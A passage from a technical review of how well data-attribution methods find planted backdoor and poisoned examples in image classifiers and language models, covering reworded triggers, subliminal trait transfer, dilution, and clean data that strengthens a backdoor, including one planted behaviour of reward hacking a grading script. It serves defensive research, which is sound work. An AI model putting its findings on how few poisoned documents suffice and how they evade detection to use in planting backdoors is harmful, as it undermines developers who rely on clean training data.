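Across nine tests on images and malware, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. With a plain influence function, precision and recall were both below 69% on the patched CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, the influence function had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

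These figures are far better than Delta-Influence's, but the tests were not equally hard. Shan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in their patch test, ten times the share that Li and colleagues poisoned in CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures had 95% precision in Shan's patch test and under 4% in Li's test. The larger share can't explain the whole gap, though, because spectral signatures had only 2% precision on a malware backdoor, where clustering and unlearning had 99%.

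The method depends on keeping the planted examples in the same cluster. If two clusters each contained enough of them to teach the backdoor, unlearning either cluster would leave the backdoor in place, and the method would miss both. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, found this problem in a related method that unlearns one data supplier's examples at a time. In an idealised setting, that method failed completely when two suppliers had the same planted examples. Rose and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a network to forget some examples differs considerably from training it without them, and that an attacker could exploit the difference.

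Copies of an example elsewhere in the data don't lower its GAS score, because for a given set of checkpoints the score depends only on the example and the query.

### What the methods need in advance

All four methods need the training data and at least one suitable query. They differ in what else they need and in how the researchers decided which examples to flag:

| Method | Other requirements | How the researchers set the cut-off |
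|---|---|---|
| GAS | Checkpoints saved during training | Removed high scorers and retrained until the answer to the query changed |
| Delta-Influence | The final model | Tried several values of τ and t on a small validation set |
| Meaning inversion | The final model and about 100 queries | Flagged the top-ranked examples |
| Clustering and unlearning | The final model and the means to fine-tune it | Checked whether unlearning a cluster raised the loss on the query |

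Li and colleagues describe Delta-Influence as needing no prior knowledge of the attack, but they chose its settings based on how well those settings separated planted from clean examples, which a developer can't do without a list of planted examples. The default values might be good enough, since a τ of 0 was generally effective and allowing one exception worked in most cases.

In principle, the meaning-inversion method can be used without knowing the trigger. But in the test with a single transformation, the researcher chose the 100 queries with the most trigger words, which requires knowing the trigger. The maths test avoided this by using the first 100 problems in the test set.

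Hammoudeh and Lowd's stopping rule needs someone who can recognise when the model has stopped giving the planted answer, but it doesn't need a list. However, it requires retraining after every round of removals, which is impractical for a large language model. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use GAS to search for the query, by looking for inputs on which an unusual number of training examples have very high influence. With GAS-L, this search had an AUPRC of at least 0.97 on the image backdoors. The developer must still have a collection of inputs that includes some with the trigger.

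Clustering and unlearning can also help show whether an error came from planted data. If unlearning each of the two clusters separately raises the loss on the query, neither can be discarded, and the method treats the error as ordinary. Shan and colleagues tested this on ordinary mistakes and on inputs altered to fool a clean model, and the method never attributed an error to planted data.

Rose and colleagues identify the suppliers of planted data by scoring each supplier by the average of its highest GAS scores. To choose a cut-off, they train clean models, calculate the same scores for those models' ordinary mistakes, and allow a false positive rate of 0.1%. This requires clean data and extra training runs, but no knowledge of the trigger or of which examples are planted.

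## What happens when the planted text is reworded or shows no sign of its purpose?

In most backdoor tests, the planted examples share a fixed feature, such as a rare token, a patch or the same insult in every response. A method can pass such a test just by detecting that feature. If the feature varies or is missing, the method has to rely on another link between a planted example and the query.

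A link can take three forms. The two texts may share words. They may produce similar activations in the model, usually because they have similar meanings. Or training on the planted example may push the parameters in a direction that makes the query's output more likely. With a fixed trigger all three normally occur together, so a high score doesn't show which of them a method uses. Changing the planted text separates them:

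| Planted text | Shared words | Similar activations | Shared gradient direction | Methods that should fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same content in other words | Few, mostly names | Yes | Yes, unless the word order changes | Keyword search, at least partly |
| Different triggers, same effect | Only in the response | Only in the response | Yes, from the response | Searching for a known trigger, comparing prompts |
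| No visible link to the behaviour | None | Hardly any | Yes, but very weak in each example | Keyword search, representation similarity, text classifiers |

The last column contains predictions based on how the methods work, and experiments have tested only some of them.

### The same content in other words

Keyword search can still find planted text after a good deal of rewording, because rewording seldom changes names and numbers. For example, the invented fact "The Lorne bridge collapsed in 1931" might become "In 1931 Lorne lost its only bridge", which keeps both "Lorne" and "1931". BM25, the usual form of keyword search, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A word that occurs in n of N documents has a weight of roughly ln(N/n). If "Lorne" occurs in ten of 5,000 documents, its weight is 6.2, about nine times the weight of a word found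 in half of them (0.7).

Representation similarity should work better still, because the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. Gradients may work less well. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so the original sentence trains it to produce "1931" after "The Lorne bridge collapsed in", while the reworded sentence trains it to produce "Lorne" after "1931". If the query asks when the bridge collapsed, only the original sentence directly trains the model to give the answer. Grosse and colleagues found that influence fell almost to zero when a training text had its key phrases in the opposite order.

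A low score for the reworded sentence may be correct, because the sentence may have taught the model little about this question even though it states the fact. A tester who had recorded the sentence as planted would still count the low score as a miss.

Research on ordinary facts, whose sources naturally vary in wording, also favours keyword search. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise three such studies. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't already know, and BM25, a keyword search method, found the sources better than TracIn or a comparison of representations. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 also beat TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients after correcting for curvature. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. None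 of these studies planted a backdoor, and documents about a fact usually name the same people and places as the question.

Gradient-based scores can themselves follow shared wording. To reduce this, Sindlinger and colleagues calculate each training example's influence on a correct sentence s⁺ and on an incorrect one s⁻ that differs only in the property of interest, and subtract:

ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

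Positive influence here means that a document supports a sentence. A document that only contains the phrase "the capital of Poland" should support "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and "The capital of Poland is Kraków" about equally, so most of its score cancels when one influence is subtracted from the other. A document that teaches the model the right answer should support only the first sentence. For a backdoor, the same comparison could be made between the planted response and a normal response to the same prompt.

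### Swapped answers in DATE-LM

Jiao and colleagues built a test to disrupt word overlap. They call their technique semi-synthetic paraphrasing, but it changes only the answers and keeps the wording of the questions.

They started with short factual questions and chose 20 swaps, each replacing one answer with another, such as Italy with Canada. They applied each swap to half of the training questions that had the original answer and left the other half correct. For example, the training data gave Canada as the country where caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created. They also added 3,000 unrelated facts, which brought the training set to 5,473 examples.

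The queries were held-out questions to which the model gave the planted answer in all five attempts. In the example Jiao and colleagues give, the model answers that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The text of this query shares only the wrong answer with the cheese question. The true answer to both is Italy, but that word appears in neither text once the answers have been changed, so the trigger is an abstract property of the question rather than a token.

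The table gives recall at 50 for each of the three models, then mean reciprocal rank for each. DataInf and EK-FAC needed too much computing power or memory for the largest model.

| Method | Recall, Pythia-1B | Recall, Llama-3.2-1B | Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | Reciprocal rank, Pythia-1B | Reciprocal rank, Llama-3.2-1B | Reciprocal rank, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 |
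| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.965 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.991 |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.475 | not run | 0.765 | 0.785 | not run |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | not run | 0.766 | 0.881 | not run |

A random ranking would have a recall at 50 of about 0.01. The dataset sizes imply about 62 planted examples per swap, so if the correct examples for a query are those with the same swap, even a perfect ranking would average no more than about 0.8. A method that identified every question whose true answer is Italy, but couldn't distinguish swapped answers from true ones, would fill half of its top 50 with planted examples and have a recall of about 0.4. Keyword search did worse than that, and the best methods on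 the two Llama models did clearly better.

Representation similarity lost the large lead it has in tests with a fixed trigger. It tied with Grad-Cos on the largest model and did worse than every gradient-based method on Pythia. That would be expected if much of its lead came from the trigger token. The test's format may also have helped the gradient-based methods. Each response is a single short answer, so the other words of a long response can't outweigh the planted part.

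Differences of a few hundredths on the small models mean little because they are based on few queries. Those models gave the planted answer to only 9% and 14% of the roughly 275 held-out questions, which yields at most about 25 and 37 queries. The largest model gave the planted answer to 44% of the questions, and models trained without the examples gave it to at most 2.3%.

Keyword search did much better on FTRACE, an older test in which documents often share wording with the questions they support. Its recall at 50 was 0.78 to 0.87 there, more than twice its recall in the new test. But the two tests use different data, and lost word overlap can't explain the whole drop. FTRACE has about ten supporting examples per question, so a perfect method could find all of them in its top 50. The recall of Grad-Cos rose from 0.13–0.26 on FTRACE to 0.49–0.63 in the new test, and breaking word overlap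 is unlikely to explain all of that. The mean reciprocal rank of keyword search rose on one model and fell on the other two, so it could still usually put one correct example near the top, perhaps because the planted answer itself is a shared word.

Jiao and colleagues also removed each method's ten top-ranked examples for each entity and retrained. The largest model then gave the planted answer to 1% of the queries when the removed examples were chosen by Grad-Cos, 20% when they were chosen by representation similarity, 27% by keyword search and 33% by Grad-Dot. Grad-Cos and representation similarity had the same recall, so the gap between them must come from which planted examples they ranked highest or from random differences between training runs. The comparison did not include a model retrained after removing random examples. The original model had given the planted answer to every query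 in all five attempts, but a second model trained on the same data might not, so some of the fall could have happened without removing anything.

On FTRACE, the documents that stated a fact were not always the ones that had the most effect on the model's answers. For the largest model, LESS found only 4% of these documents, while keyword search found 87%. Yet removing the ten documents LESS ranked highest reduced the share of correct answers to 29%, while removing keyword search's top ten reduced it to 39%. The small models showed the same pattern.

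There is little direct evidence on reworded backdoor examples. Jiao and colleagues' test measures how methods perform when a question and its planted sources share little except an answer, but it can't isolate the effect of rewording on recall. To do that, a researcher would need to plant the same backdoor in two models, once with fixed wording and once with every example reworded, check that both models had learned it, and run every method on the same queries.

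### Different triggers with the same effect

A dataset could also contain many triggers that all lead to the same kind of response. If a developer has seen only one of them, searching for it would find only the examples that contain it. Comparing prompts has the same weakness. The response is then the best remaining link, and its gradient should point in a similar direction whichever trigger comes before it.

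Li and colleagues' language-model test with several triggers comes close to this case, but they counted an example as correct only if it had the same trigger as the query. With five triggers on Llama-2, representation similarity flagged 300 examples, about 91% of which had the query's trigger. At most 26 had one of the other four triggers, so a developer who deleted everything flagged would have left nearly all of the other 1,200 planted examples in the data. A method can therefore score almost perfectly at tracing one trigger while making almost no progress towards removing the behaviour.

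The gradient-based estimators confuse triggers with one another, which wouldn't be an error if every example with the same effect counted as correct. But so much of Li and colleagues' data was planted that even a random ranking would have a precision of about 83% under that rule, so the data can't show how well the estimators would do. Planting the same triggers in a much larger set of clean data would be a fairer test.

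Some evidence from grammar suggests that influence scores can find useful examples that lack the obvious form. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study by Dai and colleagues of 15 grammatical phenomena, such as the agreement between "boy" and "himself". Dai and colleagues used filters to mark the sentences that contained each phenomenon, then looked at the most influential sentences that the filters had missed. Removing these lowered the model's accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

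RepT's near-perfect recall on harmful data without a trigger is a more favourable result for representation-based methods, because the requests varied. However, harmful requests and responses are similar in subject, which still gives these methods a lot to match. Triggers on unrelated subjects, followed by ordinary-looking responses, would be harder for them to trace.

### Text with no visible link to the behaviour

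Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a planted preference survived both filtering the training data and rewording every example. Matching words or meanings can't reliably trace such a preference, because it can be passed on without the original wording or openly stated content.

Random numbers are a purer example because they have no meaning to match. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used gradients to estimate how much each number in a set of random training sequences would push a model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite. Further training confirmed that the numbers they identified affected the answer. Their note is preliminary, and they are unsure why the effect occurs.

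The numbers with the most effect differed between models, and even between training runs that used the same recipe with a different random seed or data order. A method that uses only the text can't identify these numbers, because the text is the same for every model. It would also need information about how the particular model responds to the text during training. These differences also limit what a developer can learn by running attribution on a smaller or similar model instead of the one that misbehaved.

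*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* helps explain what such examples have in common. In two open models, it attributes a trait learned from unrelated text to a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations. Fine-tuning teaches the model to add a similar list itself. This suggests that the examples' activations share a shift in one direction, even if they otherwise reflect the examples' varied content. Representation similarity compares whole activations, so the content would probably obscure the shared shift.

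A shared push can be too weak to identify individual documents but still clear in a large collection. Suppose the gradients of clean documents vary along the trait's direction with a standard deviation of 1, and those of planted documents vary just as much but average 0.05 higher. Given one document from each group, the best guess about which is planted would be right only about 51% of the time. But the average over 4,000 planted documents has a standard error of 1/√4,000, or about 0.016, so the shift of 0.05 is more than three standard errors. A method could then identify the trait in the data while being almost unable to tell which documents carry most of it.

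The choice of query matters here too. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Kowal and colleagues found that selecting training examples by their influence on the ordinary loss brings up examples related to general concepts in the query, while selecting them by their influence on a measure of the trait itself finds the relevant examples more directly. For a planted preference, that measure could be how likely the model is to name the planted favourite, rather than its loss over a whole response.

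### Clean twins in GhostBusters

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the *Phantom Transfer* data to test attribution. They argue that simple techniques can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that attribution is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

The figures here are second-hand. They come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model. The test covers four preferences planted in the open model Gemma 3 12B, for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. It uses 4,000 planted responses, each paired with a clean response, which answers the same prompt without the preference.

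The twins allow a document to be replaced instead of deleted. Deletion also removes whatever useful training the document provided, while a swap keeps the prompt and the dataset's size. The outcome measure is the mention rate, which is how often the model names the planted favourite. Recall against the list of planted documents would reveal little, because those documents apparently make up the whole training set before any swaps, and any ranking would then have perfect precision. The useful question is which documents contribute most.

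Rosser and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the documents. One uses a language-model judge to read each document and assess its connection to the trait. The judge needs to know what the trait is, but not gradients or the trained model's parameters. It should do badly if nothing in the text indicates the trait.

MAGIC instead follows the effect of each training example through the entire training run. It treats the final model as a function of the weight given to every example and calculates how a slight change in one weight would alter the output of interest. Unlike TracIn, it accounts for how later training steps change the effect of earlier ones.

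Suppose a model has one parameter, starting at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the current example. Training on 10 moves it to 5, and then training on 2 moves it to 3.5. Without the first example, the parameter would have ended at 1, which is 2.5 lower. The first step moved the parameter by 5, but the second step halved that effect. TracIn would count the full 5, while MAGIC would count 2.5.

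This kind of calculation, called unrolling, is closer to leave-one-out retraining than an ordinary influence function is. Sindlinger and colleagues decided against it because it scales poorly to many queries, each of which requires another pass back through the training run. A single planted preference is easier to handle because one measure of the preference can serve as the only query.

These are the reported mention rates after the researchers replaced 1% of the planted documents with their clean twins and retrained:

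| How the replaced documents were chosen | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, a new version for replacements | 31% |

Removing the documents MAGIC chose lowered the mention rate by 26 percentage points, compared with nine for the judge's choices and two for random ones. So a small share of the documents had a disproportionate effect, and a method that followed training could find them much better than one that read the text. But even after MAGIC's 1% was removed, the model still named the planted favourite nearly a third of the time.

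The judge also did better than chance, which suggests that the text contained some clues. The results from GradDiff, an unsupervised method that is not given the planted trait, support this. As its name suggests, GradDiff looks for differences between the gradients of the planted and clean datasets. Barlark lists the themes it returned for the four preferences as British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. All four are close to the planted subject, and a reader could in principle notice any of them in the text. A companion method, ActDiff, which presumably compares activations, returned themes with a less clear connection.

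GradDiff helps a developer who suspects that a dataset carries a hidden trait but doesn't know which one, whereas MAGIC requires a known trait and ranks the documents behind it. Pairing each document with a twin that answers the same prompt makes GradDiff's task easier, because much of their gradients should cancel when one is subtracted from the other. But a developer with a suspicious dataset would rarely have a clean copy to compare it with.

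Replacing documents generally worked better than dropping them. Some of that benefit came from adding clean data, since replacing randomly chosen documents also helped. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a similar difference for traits that nobody had planted. Replacing the responses to a small set of prompts removed traits that remained when the prompts were dropped.

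Barlark reports that Rosser and colleagues themselves call the task "unrealistically favourable", because it makes the effects of changing the training data unusually easy to estimate. The methods were also slow and expensive to run, which may rule them out for the largest models. The researchers' preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative.

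## What happens when the planted examples are few or diluted?

Mixing planted examples with more clean data makes them harder to find, because more clean examples can rank above them. It can also change what the model learns from them, though it doesn't always weaken the backdoor.

### Twenty harmful examples in growing data

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones, so the planted share was 50%, 25% or 8%. The harmful examples had no trigger. For each query, the researchers counted how many of the 20 harmful examples were in a method's top 20, and checked whether the top-ranked example was harmful.

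Dilution hardly affected the behaviour. Llama-2 answered 90% of new harmful requests after training on the most diluted mixture, almost as many as after training on harmful examples alone. These are the attribution results for Llama-2:

| Llama-2 (%) | Recall at 50% planted | At 25% | At 8% | Top-ranked example harmful at 50% planted | At 25% | At 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50 | 25 | 8 | 50 | 25 | 8 |
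| Grad-Dot | 65.4 | 32.8 | 13.4 | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 |
| LiSSA | 65.5 | 33.8 | 14.3 | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 |
| DataInf | 58.8 | 24.0 | 13.6 | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 |
| Representation similarity | 97.9 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

Grad-Dot's recall fell by four fifths as the planted share of the data dropped from 50% to 8%, but the recall of a random ranking fell even faster. Grad-Dot did about 1.3 times as well as chance at 50% and 25%, and 1.7 times as well at 8%. Much of the fall therefore comes from the lower base rate.

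The ratio to chance slightly overstates Grad-Dot's performance on diluted data, because dilution also raises the highest possible ratio. A perfect ranking would do twice as well as chance at a planted share of 50% and 12.5 times as well at 8%. A fairer comparison is with a method that separates planted from clean examples equally well in all three mixtures. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, just far enough apart to give 65% recall when half the data is planted, the same distance would give about 45% recall at a planted share of 25% and 24% at 8%. Grad-Dot's recall was 33% and 13%, so the base rate explains most of the fall but not all of it. On Mistral, Grad-Dot's recall was never far above chance, at 52%, 27% and 11% for the same three shares.

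When 8% of the examples were harmful, the top-ranked example on Llama-2 was harmful for only 0.1% of queries. The base rate can't explain this, because a random choice would have been harmful for 8% of queries. For nearly every query, a harmless example outranked all 20 harmful ones. Gradient length is a likely reason, because a dot product favours long gradients and the 230 harmless examples are more likely than the 20 harmful ones to include one with an extremely long gradient. For a query about insider trading, both Grad-Dot and LiSSA ranked an explanation of linear regression first. But on Mistral, with the same share of harmful examples, Grad-Dot's top-ranked example was still harmful for 21% of queries.

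With dilution, the recall of representation similarity fell, but the method still ranked a harmful example first for nearly every query. Checking only the top result would therefore have missed the effect of dilution.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that backdoors often survive dilution, so even rare planted examples can matter. They pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

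The backdoor didn't form with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough in models of every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests only when the requests included a trigger. A given number of planted examples worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

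The trigger's rarity may explain this, since training on clean text that never contains the trigger does little to change the model's response to it. However, further training on clean data alone slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

The figure of 250 examples doesn't hold for every backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and left open whether complex ones need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) also reports that the count mattered rather than the share, but its backdoor needed several times as many examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a weak backdoor even when the planted share was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens. In a single training run, 1.4% of test prompts produced the planted behaviour at least once in 32 attempts.

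### False alarms in a large corpus

If the number of planted documents stays the same while the corpus grows, false alarms soon outnumber the documents that a method finds. Suppose that a method finds 90% of 250 planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones:

| Documents in the corpus | Planted documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 225 | 100 | 69% |
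| 1 million | 225 | 1,000 | 18% |
| 100 million | 225 | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 225 | 1 million | 0.02% |

In the billion-document corpus, only about one flagged document in 4,400 is planted. Reading every flagged document at a minute each would take more than eight working years. To get back to 69% precision, the method would have to flag no more than one clean document in ten million.

Real corpora are large enough for this to matter. The planted documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean documents were about as long, the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model would make up about 155 million documents. The same method would then have a precision of about 0.15%.

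A second method would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If each method had 90% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, the documents flagged by both would include about 1,000 of the billion clean ones and 202 of the planted ones, a precision of 17%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because both methods can flag the same unusual clean document.

The false alarm rate also depends on where the developer sets the cut-off. In the test with 20 harmful examples, Li and colleagues could flag exactly 20, but a developer doesn't know how many planted documents to expect. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal training data that sets the amount to remove automatically. For one backdoor, it removed all the planted examples when they made up 10% of the data, but only 3.4% of them when they made up 20%. For another, it removed all the planted examples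 when they made up 25% of the data, but it also removed a third of the clean examples, so half the data was lost.

Some attribution methods produce very few false alarms in small tests. Hammoudeh and Lowd's corrected influence scores, for example, ranked 50 planted film reviews almost perfectly among more than 67,000. But those reviews made up about 0.07% of the data, over 400 times the planted share in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus. A method with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 could do as well on the film reviews as a method with a rate of one in a billion, but only the lower rate would be good enough for a pretraining corpus.

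### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can make planted examples harder to find, but it can also help create the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that planted examples that had little effect by themselves taught the model a backdoor when combined with similar clean examples.

In one experiment, the planted examples showed reward hacking, which means gaming the test for a task instead of doing the task well. The trigger in each was a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. After fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, the researchers asked it unrelated questions, and another language model judged whether the answers were misaligned.

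The model trained only on 970 planted examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the trigger prompt, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When 80% of the 970 examples were clean, leaving about 194 planted ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. The figures average three runs, each measured at the point in training where its rate under the trigger prompt was highest.

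The effect was much larger for a harmless trait. The researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Another copy, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on 20 times as many planted lists alone led to German answers at most 4% of the time.

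In an experiment with handwritten digits, adding clean images of the digits used for the planted examples helped the trigger spread to other digits. The planted images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom-right corner, labelled "7". With or without added clean data, the patch almost always made the classifier call a new digit from 0 to 4 a seven. Adding 9,000 clean images of digits from 0 to 4 also raised the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s called sevens from 9.8% to 60.5%, although those digits never had a patch in that corner during training.

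### The regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression in which two features, the task and the trigger, compete to explain the trait:

| | Task present | Trigger present | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted example | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean example | Yes | No | No |
| Test question with the trigger | No | Yes | ? |

Planted examples alone can't show which feature matters, because the task and the trigger always occur together in them. The regression selects the explanation that requires the smallest change to the model. Clarke and colleagues assume that the model represents the task much more strongly than the trigger, since the task covers the whole form of the request and answer while the trigger may be a single name. If the task feature is five times as strong, a penalty on squared coefficients attributes 25/26 of the effect to the task and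 1/26 to the trigger. The test question contains the trigger but not the task, so the trait hardly appears.

Clean examples have the task without the trait. They rule out the task as the explanation, so the credit shifts to the trigger.

With nₚ planted and n_c clean examples, the expected share of the trait that appears on the test question is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n_c))

Here q measures how closely the clean examples match the planted ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty limits the credit given to the task and the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a.

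For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 planted examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With 100 planted examples, L stays below 0.07 however much clean data there is.

Several results support this account. Removing the names from all the number lists removed the effect. In the misalignment experiment, replacing the clean examples with general instructions lowered the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with maths problems lowered it to 6.0%. In a model trained only on planted lists, activations shifted slightly towards German whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. In a model trained on the mixture, they shifted much further when the prompt mentioned Michael and hardly at all otherwise.

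Gemma 3 4B learned the German backdoor from 50,000 planted lists with no clean data, which should be impossible under the regression formula. The language-model experiments also used small models, nearly always fine-tuned with LoRA, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with Clarke and colleagues' results. For every harmful request with the trigger, Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data also included a harmful request without it, followed by a refusal. The data therefore contrasted requests with and without the trigger even before they added more clean data.

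### Which examples are responsible?

A planted backdoor test counts only the planted examples as correct answers, which leaves out part of the cause in the German experiment. Neither the planted lists nor the clean lists produced German answers on their own, so both groups caused the behaviour under the counterfactual definition of responsibility.

Removing the planted lists lowers the rate of German answers by 72 percentage points, and so does removing the clean ones. Additive scores can't represent this, because they would imply that removing both lowers the rate by 144 points, which is impossible. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) point out in *STRIDE* that gradient-based and representation-based methods both implicitly assume that the effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' individual effects.

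The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, averages each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could join. If the planted lists count as one contributor and the clean lists as another, whichever joins second adds the full 72 points, so each group gets 36. If each group's credit is split equally among its lists, each of the 5,000 planted lists gets 20 times as much as each of the 100,000 clean ones. A ranking of individual lists would still put the planted ones first, but it would not show that the clean lists as a group matter just as much.

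An influence function gives another answer because it considers only a slight change in one example's weight. In the regression, such a change affects L in proportion to 1/nₚ² for a planted example and 1/(a + n_c)² for a closely matched clean one. With 5,000 planted and 100,000 clean examples, each planted example has 400 times the influence of a clean one. The clean examples combined have only a twentieth of the planted examples' total influence, although the backdoor would not exist without them. There are so many clean examples that changing one's weight slightly barely affects L.

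With 20,000 planted and 5,000 clean examples, the order reverses, and each clean example has about 16 times the influence of a planted one. A method that calculated influence perfectly would then rank the clean examples first and score zero precision at the top of the ranking. These results come from a simplified model, and no one has yet checked them by running attribution methods on Clarke and colleagues' data.

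The right answer depends on what the developer wants to know. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues found that ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight, even when they calculated both effects exactly. A developer who suspects tampering wants to find the planted examples, so any clean ones on the list are false alarms, but a developer who wants to know why the model misbehaves needs to know about both groups. Deleting the clean group would also stop the German answers, but the planted lists would remain in the data, and the backdoor could return if someone later added ordinary number lists.

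The usual control, a model trained without the planted examples, can't reveal this dependence because it shows only that the planted examples are necessary. A second control, trained on the planted examples alone, would show whether they are also sufficient. If they aren't, a tester should record the contrasting clean examples as a separate group instead of counting them as errors. The second control is also useful in practice, because a developer who checks a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could find almost nothing wrong, as Clarke and colleagues did with the reward-hacking examples, and then create the backdoor by mixing that dataset with clean data.

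## How many planted examples must be found before the behaviour goes away?

Even when an attribution method has a good recovery score, deleting the planted examples it finds and retraining may not remove the backdoor. If the examples it misses are enough to teach the behaviour, the retrained model will behave much as before.

Let P be the number of planted examples and m the smallest number that still works. A method with recall r leaves (1 − r)P planted examples in the data. The backdoor disappears only if this is less than m, which means that

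r > 1 − m/P

If someone plants 500 examples (P = 500) and 100 are enough to produce the behaviour (m = 100), recall must exceed 80%. Finding 400 leaves exactly 100, which still work, so the method has to find at least 401. If someone plants 5,000 examples and m stays at 100, recall must exceed 98%. If they plant only 110, it must exceed about 9%. A recall of 60% would therefore be enough in the last case but not in the first two.

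Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors failed with 100 planted documents and worked with 250. If 500 such documents were planted, somewhere between 50% and 80% of them would have to be found and removed before the backdoor failed.

The rule assumes that only the number of planted examples matters, so any 100 of them would work as well as any other 100. It also assumes a sharp cut-off, whereas a real backdoor may weaken gradually as examples are removed.

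### Removing some of the planted images

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested partial removal of planted examples in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They added a small white pattern to 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training data, and gave all 500 the same label. They then removed a random share of the 500, retrained from scratch, and measured how often the new model correctly classified test images with the pattern.

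Removing less than 80% of the 500 planted images brought no improvement. Removing 80% didn't end the backdoor either, so the remaining 100 images could sustain it, and the required recall is above 80%. The minimum number of images needed to sustain the backdoor is probably well below 100, because the researchers saw similar trends when they planted only 100. If all 100 had been necessary, removing ten would have ended the backdoor.

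Other kinds of tampering don't have such a threshold. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs, each batch of mislabelled images they removed made the retrained model more accurate on those two classes. This may be because the correctly labelled cats and dogs contradict the swapped ones, whereas no clean image contains the trigger, so none contradicts the backdoor.

The threshold also doesn't apply to every way of removing a backdoor. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) edits the trained model instead of retraining it, shrinking the parameters that matter much more to the flagged examples than to the rest of the data. In the same test, SSD removed the backdoor when the researchers had identified only 50 of the 500 planted images. This works because all 500 share a trigger, so the parameters that respond to it in 50 images also respond to it in the other 450.

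However, SSD lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 90.5%, and by about three on CIFAR-100. It also failed completely on the swapped labels, which didn't depend on a few unusually important parameters. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) modifies SSD for cases where a developer knows only some of the planted examples, and reports that this cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

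### When a few examples do most of the work

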